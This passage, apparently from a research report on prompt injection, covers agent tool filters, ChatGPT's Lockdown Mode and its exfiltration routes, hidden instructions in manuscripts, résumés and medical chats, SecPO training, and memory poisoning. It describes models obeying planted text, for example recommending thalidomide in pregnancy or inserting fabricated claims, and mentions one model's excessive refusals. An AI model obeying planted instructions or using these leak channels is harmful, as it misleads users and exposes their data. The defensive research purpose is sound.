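That last gain may be smaller against real attackers. One of SPILLWAY's removal rules matches the standard wording of AgentDojo's attack, and an agent that never sees the planted text is less likely to be distracted by it. A real attacker would word the text differently. The finding that no attacks succeeded is better supported, because Lim and colleagues also ran the destination check with one of the models without the removal rules or the reviewing model, and the check still stopped every attack.

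Neither system lost much ability to do ordinary tasks, but the loss can be greater when the correct destination appears only in untrusted text. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns an organisation's written policies into fixed rules for tool calls. Its rule for AgentDojo's bank allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in past transactions. The rule reduced the attack success rate from 46.5 per cent to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a new bill, and the correct account number appears only in the bill, so the rule blocks payment to that account as well as to the attacker's.

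Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes rules for each request. Sixteen attacks got past it, all in tasks where the user had not given the recipient's account number. If a user says only "pay the bill", the account number has to come from a document, and the software must either use that number or refuse to pay. An organisation can avoid this choice for regular payments by keeping its own list of approved accounts, but someone still has to check each new supplier before adding it.

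In Shavit's results, with lookups of the user's own data exempt, a list of allowed tools let 9.6 per cent of attacks reach their harmful step, and adding limits on arguments reduced this to 4.3 per cent. The share of ordinary tasks with at least one suspicious call rose from 8.8 to 25.4 per cent. The extra calls would go to a person or a second model for review instead of being blocked outright. These figures come from replaying old logs, which assumes that an agent never finds a way around a refused call.

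### What the tests leave out

AgentDojo's standard attack does not adapt to the defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that such fixed tests often make defences look much better than they are, although some designs that restrict an agent's actions held up against adaptive attacks. They also found that attacks succeeded most often when the user let the agent's choice of action depend on what it read.

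An attacker can get past a tool filter without more persuasive wording by choosing a goal that the allowed tools can achieve. AgentDojo pairs every attacker goal with every user task in the same environment, so many of its attacks ask for something that the filtered agent has no tool to do. A real attacker can often choose a more suitable goal. For example, someone who plants text in an invoice can guess that the agent reading it will have a payment tool. For that attacker, the average success rate of 6.5 per cent is probably much too low, and the rate in cases where the user's task and the attack need the same tools is a better guide.

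The tool filter results also give little evidence about later effects. Each AgentDojo test ends after one user task. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that if a user gave the agent several tasks in the same conversation, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait for a task that came with the right tools. The filter would then grant the payment tool for a legitimate payment, with the planted instruction already in the context window. One of the ten goals Zhang and colleagues set for Gemini CLI was to plant a malicious memory, and their tester achieved it only without the filter. But they studied only single sessions, so their results do not show what a stored memory would do later.

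These figures include almost no attacks that do harm through the agent's answer alone. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with planted text that makes the agent recommend that hotel. AgentDojo has an attacker goal of this type among its travel tasks, and it was one of the few that still succeeded against the rules in *NOMOS*, because it involved no tool call for the rules to block. Lim and colleagues leave such goals out of their main attack success rate and state that no check on destinations covers injected text in an answer or in a message to a legitimate recipient.

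If an injection made the purchasing manager's assistant give the wrong price in its summary of the supplier's contract, a benchmark that checks only for forbidden actions would record the attack as failed. AgentDojo's code also checks whether the agent did what the user asked, so it could count the summary as an unfinished task, but the attack success rate would still not include the error.

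## What does ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode block, and what does it leave open?

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits many of the features that contact outside servers. OpenAI built it to keep a misled model from sending a user's data to an attacker. Planted text can still reach the model, and memory and file uploads work as before. The purchasing manager could turn it on to stop the rival quotations from reaching the supplier, but planted text could still make the summary of the contract wrong.

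### From large organisations to personal accounts

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody is likely ever to solve prompt injection completely. It added that agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user, "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025). On 13 February 2026, the company launched Lockdown Mode for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) said the mode was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most other people did not need it.

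On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to self-managed Business accounts. OpenAI also began recommending it to people who want more caution when working with sensitive information. The purchasing manager, though not a prominent target, holds confidential prices and so fits that description.

The February announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which warn users about certain features that use the network but don't block anything. Lockdown Mode is a deterministic control that turns some features off entirely because OpenAI could not give strong guarantees about them.

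### How a web request carries data out

An assistant that can only read the web can still send data out, because requesting a page sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. Servers commonly keep a record of these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to make a model request an address containing private data, then read the data in the server's records. The user may notice nothing, because the request can happen in the background while an image loads, and the model's reply doesn't have to mention anything sensitive.

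A simple remedy is to let the assistant contact only approved sites. *Silent Egress* (2026) found that this worked well when the attacker's site was clearly not on the list, while prompts telling the model to treat web content as data gave limited protection. OpenAI considers such lists incomplete because a trusted site may forward a request to another site. Strict lists also produce many false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without reading them.

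By default, ChatGPT checks a page's exact address instead of the site's reputation. A separate program, which has no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT can fetch an address automatically if this program has already recorded it, because an address that is public independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise the software tells the model to try another site, or warns the user and lets them decide.

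This check has two weaknesses for someone with very sensitive data. The user may approve a request that should have failed. Even a request for a public address also reveals to the server which page the assistant chose, so the choice among several pages could in principle carry a little information, like the choice among eight fixed acknowledgements in the earlier example.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI has already stored, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The attacker's server therefore receives nothing, whatever address the model requests. This protection doesn't depend on software judging whether the address is safe or on the user responding to a warning. It covers only outgoing data, because the stored copy still contains whatever its author wrote, including any malicious instructions.

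The drawback is that search results may be old, incomplete or missing. OpenAI's help page for a similar workspace feature, offline web search, explains that ChatGPT can read a page only if the index or cache contains it, and suggests otherwise uploading the material or pasting in the text. If the manager wanted the supplier's latest price list and the cache didn't have it, the obvious solution would be to upload it. That would avoid a live request by ChatGPT but put more of the supplier's text into the context window.

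### The exits that each restriction closes

The table follows OpenAI's current help page for Lockdown Mode. Deep research compiles a report from many sources, and Canvas is a workspace for writing and code.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Exit that this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only cached pages | Web addresses that carry private data to a server |
| Web images | ChatGPT cannot fetch images from the web and may not show images in ordinary replies | Image requests that send data in the background |
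| Deep research | Off | The many searches and page visits behind one report |
| Agent mode | Off | Actions on websites, such as filling in a form |
| Canvas networking | Code made in Canvas cannot use the network | Messages from that code to outside servers |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | Requests to the server that holds the file |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or write actions where these conflict with the mode's protections | Queries to outside services, and changes that an outsider could see |

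In the supplier example, the image restriction stops the application from loading an image from the supplier's server when it displays the summary. Users can still upload their own images and generate new ones.

An attack from 2025 shows why OpenAI might turn deep research off altogether. Outside researchers reported that a planted email could mislead ChatGPT when the user asked for deep research on that day's messages. According to OpenAI, the attack worked in half of the tests. Such a task combines a mailbox of private data, text that strangers wrote and a long series of web requests that the user is unlikely to check individually.

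Canvas code normally runs in an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent. In Lockdown Mode the user cannot give that consent, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading them to approve the connection. The restriction is inconvenient when the code has a good reason to contact a server.

### What stays the same

Lockdown Mode does not change memory or manual file uploads. If planted text causes ChatGPT to save a note, that note can still return in a later conversation. The supplier's contract is uploaded manually, so it still reaches the model.

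Users can still share conversations in Lockdown Mode. If the manager shares a chat that includes a rival's quotation, anyone who opens it can read the price, even without an injection. The mode also doesn't change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models, which users control through a different setting. Workspace administrators can adjust many of these features separately.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't cover network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has its own restrictions, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that the agent runs without network access by default. On a developer's own computer, the operating system typically confines it to the current project, and an approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. Developers can turn on network access, either fully or for a list of approved sites, and OpenAI labels this option Elevated Risk.

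Network access also creates new ways for planted text to reach Codex. In its September 2025 safety documentation for the GPT-5-Codex model, OpenAI noted that Codex could now encounter untrusted text in websites, documentation and search results as well as in the user's code. A successful injection might leak the code, add a hidden weakness to it or delete files. A developer who has turned on network access in Codex therefore remains exposed after turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, and has to change the Codex setting too.

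### Who can turn the restrictions off

On personal accounts and self-managed Business accounts, the user turns Lockdown Mode on in the security settings and can turn it off for a single chat. This is practical for someone who occasionally needs live browsing, but it means the permitted tools depend on the user's judgement. The manager might read in a reply that the task requires live web access. That could be true, or text in the contract could have caused the reply, and the manager would have no easy way to tell which. A chat with the mode off may also retrieve memories from chats that had it on.

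In managed workspaces, such as those of large companies, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. The role's restrictions apply even if another role grants the restricted feature, and they last until a workspace owner removes the person or group from the Lockdown Mode role.

Managed workspaces can still have more ways for data to leave, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app in them. OpenAI leaves that choice to administrators, since some organisations depend on apps for essential work. Administrators can also choose which actions an app allows, for example letting ChatGPT search a document store but not edit it. The store's own permissions still apply, so ChatGPT cannot open a file that the employee has no right to see.

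On personal accounts, OpenAI makes more of these decisions itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported at the June rollout that apps could still read data they had already copied into ChatGPT, but could not contact the outside service or change anything in it. Reading a copy, like reading a cached page, is safer because no request goes out. OpenAI's current description is less specific. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode blocks live access and write actions when they "conflict with its security protections", and that financial and shopping features are unavailable.

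### How OpenAI grades app actions

To help administrators choose, OpenAI grades app actions by how easily they could leak data. It recommends against the high-risk ones for anyone using Lockdown Mode and advises caution with the medium-risk ones.

| Action | Grade |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High |
| Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High |
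| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium |
| Reading through a trusted app | Medium, but lower than writing |
| Reading from an index that administrators manage | Medium |

The risk grade for a write action in a trusted app depends on who can see the result. The risk is medium if the manager's assistant adds a note to a record that only the purchasing team can open, but high if it comments on a document that the supplier can also open, because the comment could contain a rival's price. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable a write action unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see its effects.

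Reading through an untrusted app changes nothing but is still high risk, probably because the app's operator receives the query, which can carry private data just as a web address can. A trusted app's operator is less likely to misuse the query, but the app may return private data that an attacker wants to send out by another route. It may also return an attacker's instructions, since even a trusted email provider delivers messages from strangers.

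These grades measure the risk of a leak, not the damage an action can do. OpenAI's criteria would assign a medium risk to letting the assistant edit a company's list of approved suppliers if only trusted employees can see the list. But a hidden instruction in the contract could make the assistant add the supplier, who would benefit without receiving any data. Administrators therefore need to assess separately what each write action could change. Eligible Enterprise and Edu customers can review app activity records, which may help them discover such an edit afterwards but does not prevent it.

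### How much protection the mode gives

OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode stops every leak. Risks remain from apps that are still enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new attack techniques. OpenAI also warns that a malicious instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and the accuracy of its answers.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, judged that the mode "looks really good" because it uses deterministic rules to remove the data-sending part of the lethal trifecta. The Decoder called the mode "a band-aid, not a fix" because it blocks only the last step of an attack. Blocking that step is still a large gain for someone who mainly wants to keep data from leaving.

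Willison also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data, because otherwise the mode would be unnecessary. He later added a comment by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who did not dispute this inference but wrote that the mode "is not meant for everyone". Stuckey recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, and said that for them the protection is worth the lost features.

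The default settings stop many attacks. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that most of the attempts it knew of failed because the model refused, and that ChatGPT's address check was designed to catch the rest. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave the deployed ChatGPT product an invented secret and asked it to summarise web pages with planted instructions. The secret did not appear in any of 48 replies. The same kinds of planted text made the underlying model reveal a secret in up to 100 per cent of attempts through OpenAI's developer interface, which lacks the product's added safeguards.

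The researchers could not tell which part of the product made the difference, or whether it used the same model. They only checked whether ChatGPT's replies contained the secret, and did not test connected apps. Their result is also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7.4 per cent, which would be far too high for someone whose attackers can try many times. Willison's inference therefore still seems right, although the test suggests that an ordinary user is not an easy target.

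Security researchers have also found ways for data to leave ChatGPT that OpenAI had not intended. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) disclosed one in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had already fixed it on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News (2026). In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that Check Point had found a weakness in another component of the application that undermined Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI had patched the weakness on 18 September.

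Lockdown Mode can therefore prevent data leaks only if OpenAI's list of the ways data can leave is complete, and the company has to update that list whenever the application changes.

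## What can a cached page or uploaded file do to a model without tools?

A cached page or uploaded file can make a model without tools give a false or slanted answer each time the system reads the stored copy. Most of the evidence comes from scientific manuscripts. In one 2025 test, hidden text in the files reversed 84 per cent of chatbots' recommendations. Some newer models resist such attacks much better, but others released in 2026 do not.

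### Copies that outlast the original

Cached browsing in Lockdown Mode can preserve malicious text that the live site no longer contains, because a cache keeps a page as it was when the software fetched it. If an attacker plants an instruction on a supplier's website and the supplier removes it a day later, an assistant that opens a copy cached during that day still reads the instruction, until the operator refreshes or deletes the copy.

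An uploaded file has no live version for anyone to correct. Where the system stores the file determines how often its text re-enters the model's context, and for which users.

| Where the file is | When the model reads the planted text | Who may get an altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| One upload in a chat | With the first question, and usually with later ones in that chat | The person who uploaded it |
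| A project file | In every chat that draws on the project's files | Everyone who works in the project |
| A shared document index | Whenever a search of the index returns that passage | Anyone who asks a matching question |

The shared index is probably the hardest to monitor. The software typically splits documents into passages and gives the model the ones that best match a question. A planted passage may go unretrieved for months and then shape an answer to someone who has never opened the document it came from. Such an index can reduce outgoing requests, as OpenAI points out, but the planted text stays in it.

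Repeated reading also gives the attacker more chances without further work. If a planted instruction misled the model in only 2 per cent of readings, and each reading were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 readings would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real readings are not fully independent, since the same model reads the same text each time, but the questions vary and the instruction may work with one of them.

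Deleting the file stops the assistant from reading it again but does not correct summaries that people have already copied elsewhere or notes that the assistant has saved to persistent memory.

### How an answer does damage

If the model has no tools, the attacker needs someone to act on the model's reply. For example, the purchasing manager might sign a contract after reading a false summary. If the manager asked for a comparison of suppliers, the planted text could move one supplier up the list. The reply could also contain a misleading link, which would open in the manager's browser, where restrictions on the model's tools do not apply.

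Even when a model has no tools, another program sometimes acts on its reply. An employer's software might have a model score each job application, then reject every applicant below a threshold, possibly before any person reads the model's answer. An operator therefore has to consider everything that uses the model's output as well as the functions the model can call.

### Hidden text in scientific manuscripts

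Several research teams have studied content-only manipulation by asking models to review scientific papers containing planted text. These attacks required no tool calls, because the attacker's goal was to influence the review.

For *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (2026), Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues uploaded 180 medical manuscripts to four chatbots in July and August 2025. They asked each chatbot whether a journal should accept each manuscript, then uploaded the manuscript again with hidden text asking for the opposite recommendation. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4 per cent). The rate was 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 97.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 82.8 per cent for GPT-4 and 57.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

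In a third round, the prompt instructed the chatbots to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript. The chatbots' own recommendations still changed in 76.8 per cent of cases. DeepSeek reported the hidden text in 61.1 per cent of the manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99.4 per cent, so detecting an instruction does not reliably stop a model from following it. Claude reported the text in 98.8 per cent and changed its recommendation in 38.9 per cent.

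Tomazini and colleagues conclude that the warning did little, but their detailed figures suggest that its effect depended on what the hidden text asked for. The chatbots had accepted most papers at first, so 643 of the 720 tests tried to turn an acceptance into a rejection, the reverse of what a dishonest author wants. In those tests, the warning reduced the hidden text's success rate only from 86 to 81 per cent. In the 77 tests that tried to turn a rejection into an acceptance, the rate fell from 75 to 40 per cent, and it fell for all four chatbots. This sample is small, but a warning may be more useful against self-promotion than the overall result implies.

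A manipulated review can also leave out problems that the model would otherwise have reported. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) made four versions of one urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws. Three small models reviewed each version 30 times under each condition. With hidden praise in the paper, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all, and the share of reviews that found every flaw in the methods section fell from 56.3 to 25.6 per cent. Two of the models still accepted every paper when given a stricter prompt that encouraged criticism. The third, GPT-4o mini, asked for minor revisions but still gave higher scores.

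Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, some much newer, on 898 papers from three rounds of AI conferences. For each model, they selected the papers it had rated below 8 out of 10 and measured how many reached at least 8 once the file contained a hidden instruction. The ranges below cover the three conference rounds.

| Model | Release | Low-rated papers that reached 8 or more |
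|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 25.8 to 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 65.3 to 70.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0 to 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3 to 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3 to 71.3% |

The newest model in the test was among the easiest to manipulate, so how a model is trained seems to matter more than when it was released. GPT-5.4's low figure is partly because it is a strict reviewer and rarely gives an 8. But its scores rose at all in only 7 to 13 per cent of papers, so it does seem to resist this attack. Its reviews listed fewer criticisms in about a third of the papers, but this may be ordinary variation between reviews, since the researchers did not compare two reviews of the same clean copy.

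### Injected medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Half of the conversations contained planted text that either tailored a harmful suggestion to the patient's situation or cited invented research and guidelines. The study describes no tools, and the harm came entirely from the models' advice.

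The models recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with planted text (94.4 per cent), compared with 3.7 per cent of those without it. Two exchanges later, the bad recommendation persisted in 69.4 per cent. One planted passage can therefore affect later answers in a chat, including answers to a direct question about safety.

Lee and colleagues also tried a refined attack on three leading models of October 2025. The test case was a pregnant patient and thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. Five attempts per model give only a rough estimate of how often the attack succeeds, but none of the models recommended the drug without it.

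These rates probably overstate the risk from an uploaded file. Lee and colleagues simulated compromised software that added the text to the patient's own message. The models received it as part of the user's request, so training them to distrust documents would not have helped. The study is more informative about what happens once a model accepts false evidence. Patients often lack the knowledge to notice the resulting error.

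### Rankings of job applicants

A ranking can change even if the planted text has only a small effect on each score. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding text to some of the résumés a model had to rank. The added text helped most when the candidates were similarly qualified and few of them used it. The advantage shrank as more candidates used it, and eventually collapsed. When the candidates differed in quality, the effect was smaller on average, but a weaker candidate sometimes overtook a stronger one near the cut-off.

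In that study, DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured candidates who added either plain self-promotion or instructions, while GPT-4o-mini largely ignored the self-promotion but was more vulnerable to instructions. Conditions would most favour an attacker if the purchasing manager were comparing several similar offers and only one contained planted text.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) distinguishes hidden instructions from hidden false qualifications, such as years of experience the applicant does not have. It argues that an instruction works only if the screening system is vulnerable to it, while a false qualification can raise the score in any system that counts qualifications. With a false qualification, the model does what the employer asked but uses false information.

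### Evidence from real use

People do plant such text outside laboratories. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that an audit in July 2025 found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 preprints. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study that found hidden injections in around 1 per cent of about 200,000 real résumés collected by a screening company. The share had risen over the previous year or two.

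These counts show attempts, some of which may have had no effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of a hidden prompt taken from real preprints. GPT-4o still listed weaknesses although the prompt asked it not to, and it rated the papers highly with or without the prompt. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. A person who asks a chatbot for a balanced opinion does not have that protection.

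The clearest evidence of an effect in real use comes from the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, who had assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models. As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers put a hidden instruction in every submitted paper, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

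The organisers identified 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1 per cent of the total, and a person checked every case. The conference removed these reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers who wrote them. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch mainly people who pasted a model's output straight into their review. Others may have noticed the phrases and deleted them.

The count cannot give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model. It does show that text planted in a file can pass through a model and into an official decision process without the person in between removing it. The organisers' phrases were harmless, but an instruction to praise the paper would get through in the same way. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reported that another conference, NeurIPS, has also used the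 method and that some scientists object to it. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML's organisers accepted hidden prompts for detection but compared an author's hidden request for a good review to a bribe.

None of this shows how often planted text has led to an undeserved publication, a bad hire or harm to a patient. Such cases would be hard to find because a manipulated answer can look like an ordinary mistake or a matter of opinion.

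### Showing sources and checking the original

An assistant can show the passage behind each claim. If the summary of the supplier's contract linked the price to the relevant clause, the manager could check it in seconds. This works well for catching false statements about text the manager can see. A link to a part of the page that looked blank would also be a warning.

But a clause that the summary omits has no citation, because the summary makes no claim about it. The model can also accurately cite a false source, like the invented guidelines in the medical study. A citation to a cached page has to link to the copy that the model read. If it links to the live page and the owner has since corrected it, the reader cannot see where the error came from.

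The manager can check the original for the few facts that decide the deal, such as the price, the duration and the conditions for ending it. But to be sure the summary omits nothing important, the manager has to read the whole contract. Choi and colleagues suggest using models for structured tasks such as plagiarism checks, while people remain fully responsible for scientific judgement. This limits the damage from a manipulated answer, but it also loses much of the time the model would have saved.

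Lee and colleagues recommend having several models verify an answer. But a second model that reads the same file also reads the planted text, and when Tomazini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on manuscripts, the same wording changed the recommendations of all four chatbots. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a file is clean. Disagreement would often be a false alarm, since the four chatbots agreed on only 66 per cent of the unaltered manuscripts.

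### Reading only what a person can see

Much of the planted text in these studies is invisible to a human reader, so software could remove hidden text before the model reads the file. The simplest filters, which look for text that is tiny or matches the background colour, are easy to run but incomplete. Li, Xiong and colleagues used files in which the displayed words differed from the words that software extracted, which these filters would miss.

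A more thorough method is to turn each page into an image and extract the text from it, so that the model receives only what a person would see. This requires more computing, and a recognition error in a table of prices could itself produce a false summary. The method also discards useful hidden text, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

Neither method removes an instruction that the attacker leaves visible, perhaps on page 40 of a contract that nobody will read in full. *ResumeShield* treats concealment as only a way to deliver the attack, and argues that the weakness is letting an applicant's text reach the model as instructions. Figures can carry attacks too. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulated text and images on 1,136 papers. Planted instructions succeeded in up to 80 per cent of attempts against powerful commercial models.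 Slight alterations to figures raised the sum of eight ratings by up to 14.11 points, although the attackers needed access to a model's internal calculations to design them.

Zhao and colleagues propose searching for attacks instead of hidden text. Their software divides a paper into paragraphs and figures and compares each one with a database of known attacks. Checking each part separately makes a short instruction easier to find in a long document. In their tests, the method flagged no papers that contained no attack, but it may miss attacks that don't resemble any in the database.

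An attacker may be able to influence a model without giving it any instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which researchers reworded papers without changing their scientific content. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, even though the papers contained no instructions for a filter to remove.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

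Developers can also train the model to treat instructions in a file as content. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe a method that starts from an ordinary model and gives untrusted text its own role tag. Their aim is for the trained model to answer a file with planted text as the original model would have answered the clean file:

P_trained(answer | file with planted text) = P_original(answer | clean file)

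P is the probability that a model gives a particular answer. The developers can calculate the right-hand side because they make the training examples by adding planted text to clean files. For each example, an automated attacker makes 240 attempts to divert the model, and the most effective text goes into the training data. Training then makes the answer to the user's request more likely and the answer to the planted request less likely.

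Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method than SecPO, used weaker attacks in training. It also kept the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on the attacked file, which was the behaviour it was supposed to correct. SecPO instead keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on the clean file. In a test without tools, an attacker with up to 800 attempts per example succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 93.7 per cent of cases. Training on stronger attacks reduced this to 60.9 per cent, and also switching to behaviour on the clean file reduced it to 13.3 per cent.

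Chen and colleagues also compared the two methods on agents with tools. In one pair of runs, the user wanted a financial report on Tesla, and planted text contained an instruction to add a fabricated claim that its shares had no chance of falling. The Meta-SecAlign model copied the claim into the report, while the SecPO model completed the report without it. In another pair, the Meta-SecAlign model emailed an analysis with an invented "guaranteed" minimum share price for Rivian, and the SecPO model left the price out. In a legal example, the Meta-SecAlign model included a law that does not exist, and the SecPO model did not.

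In these examples the planted text was in the descriptions of the agents' tools, not in an uploaded document. But the harm was in the content of the report, so the results are relevant to a model that can only write. Chen and colleagues chose the pairs as illustrations. Their wider test, which better indicates how often each model failed, contained 1,838 cases. In 481 of them, the planted text was meant to change something central to the user's task, such as a conclusion or a value.

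| Model | Attack success, all cases | Attack success, 481 close cases | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 50.8% | 58.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 45.9% | 55.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 7.6% | 12.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | 27.2% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 58.2% |

The comparison between companies is rough because the models did not all run in the same agent software. Every model did worse on the close cases, which suggests that planted text is harder to resist when it concerns the same subject as the user's request. An attack that puts a false price in a contract summary is one example.

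Training the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took seven hours on eight specialised processors, using attacks already generated for a smaller model. Its average score on six ordinary benchmarks hardly changed, from 88.9 to 89.1 per cent. But strong resistance can make a model less useful. Claude Opus 5.0 completed the fewest tasks under attack, and on a separate test without attacks it completed 70.0 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to excessive refusals.

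SecPO also requires the software to label untrusted text correctly, so the model may still obey text that a user pastes into their own message. Contracts are a further problem because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as a duty to give 90 days' notice. Chen and colleagues trained their model to disregard planted instructions, and say that other training data might better teach a model to report them without obeying them. Until developers test SecPO on contracts, they can't rule out that a model trained with it will omit a clause the manager needs to know about.

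Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to rely more on misleading information, such as a false bug report, from which the model draws the wrong conclusion by itself. Better resistance to instructions would not solve this problem. For example, an employer would still have to check with the university whether an applicant earned the degree listed on a résumé.

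## How do planted instructions persist in memory?

An instruction planted in a file can outlast the session in which a model reads it if the assistant saves part of it to persistent memory and retrieves it later. In tests published in May 2026, a single document affected more than half of GPT-5.5's later conversations on a related subject. Removing the model's tool for saving memories made storage less likely but did not prevent it, because some assistants use a separate program to save memories.

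### From one session to the next

The false note that the company has vetted the supplier can affect a later shortlist only if the model reads the contract, the assistant stores the note and recalls it in a later session, and the model then uses it in an answer or action.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations. Let U be what the assistant receives in the first session, including the user's request and any attached document, and let M be the memories it already holds. A writing step W chooses what to save, so the memory afterwards is

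M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later session the user makes a new request, U′. A recall step R selects some of the stored memories, and the model answers using both:

answer = Model(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The contract is part of U but not of U′, so it can reach the later answer only through M′. The attacker doesn't need access to the memory store and takes no part in the later session. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises much earlier research for assuming an attacker who could already write to the memory store or log in as the user, neither of which is necessary for an attack through a malicious web page.

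*MemoryDojo* (2026) extends the description to a series of sessions, each starting with the memory left by the previous one. The effects of a planted note can therefore accumulate. If the purchasing manager's assistant recalls the false note while comparing suppliers, it might save a second note recording that this supplier came first. Deleting the original note would then leave the second one in place.

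### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four "write channels" through which an agent adds to its long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers a save and what determines the content saved.

| Channel | What starts the save | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself |
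| Standing policy | New content that seems to fit a general rule from the developer, such as saving important information | The model's judgement of what the rule covers |
| Automatic summarising | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model's choice of what matters |
| Turning experience into a procedure | A completed task that seems worth repeating | The model's judgement of which steps belong in the procedure |

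An explicit request should come from the user, but a model may also obey one in a document, for the same reasons that make prompt injection possible.

Planted text can create a standing policy without containing an instruction. The supplier's contract might include a plain statement that the company completed its checks on the supplier last year. An assistant with a rule to save useful business information could store that sentence, and a filter that looks for commands wouldn't flag it.

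Automatic summarising reduces a long conversation to a few statements. Dash and colleagues point out that summarising prompts typically don't tell the model to separate what the user said from what a document said. The supplier's claim about itself could therefore reappear as a fact about the purchasing manager's company.

Saved procedures can do more damage than saved facts because they directly control later tasks. If text in a contract adds a step to an agent's procedure for registering suppliers, and the agent saves that procedure, it may repeat the step for every new supplier. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as sound. Dash and colleagues argue that this would entrench a malicious step over time. Their benchmark covers only one later session, so it does not test that prediction.

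If the model saves to memory by calling a function, an operator who disables that function blocks saves prompted by explicit requests or standing policies. Summarising can continue, because the software around the model may start it automatically.

### How often assistants store a planted memory

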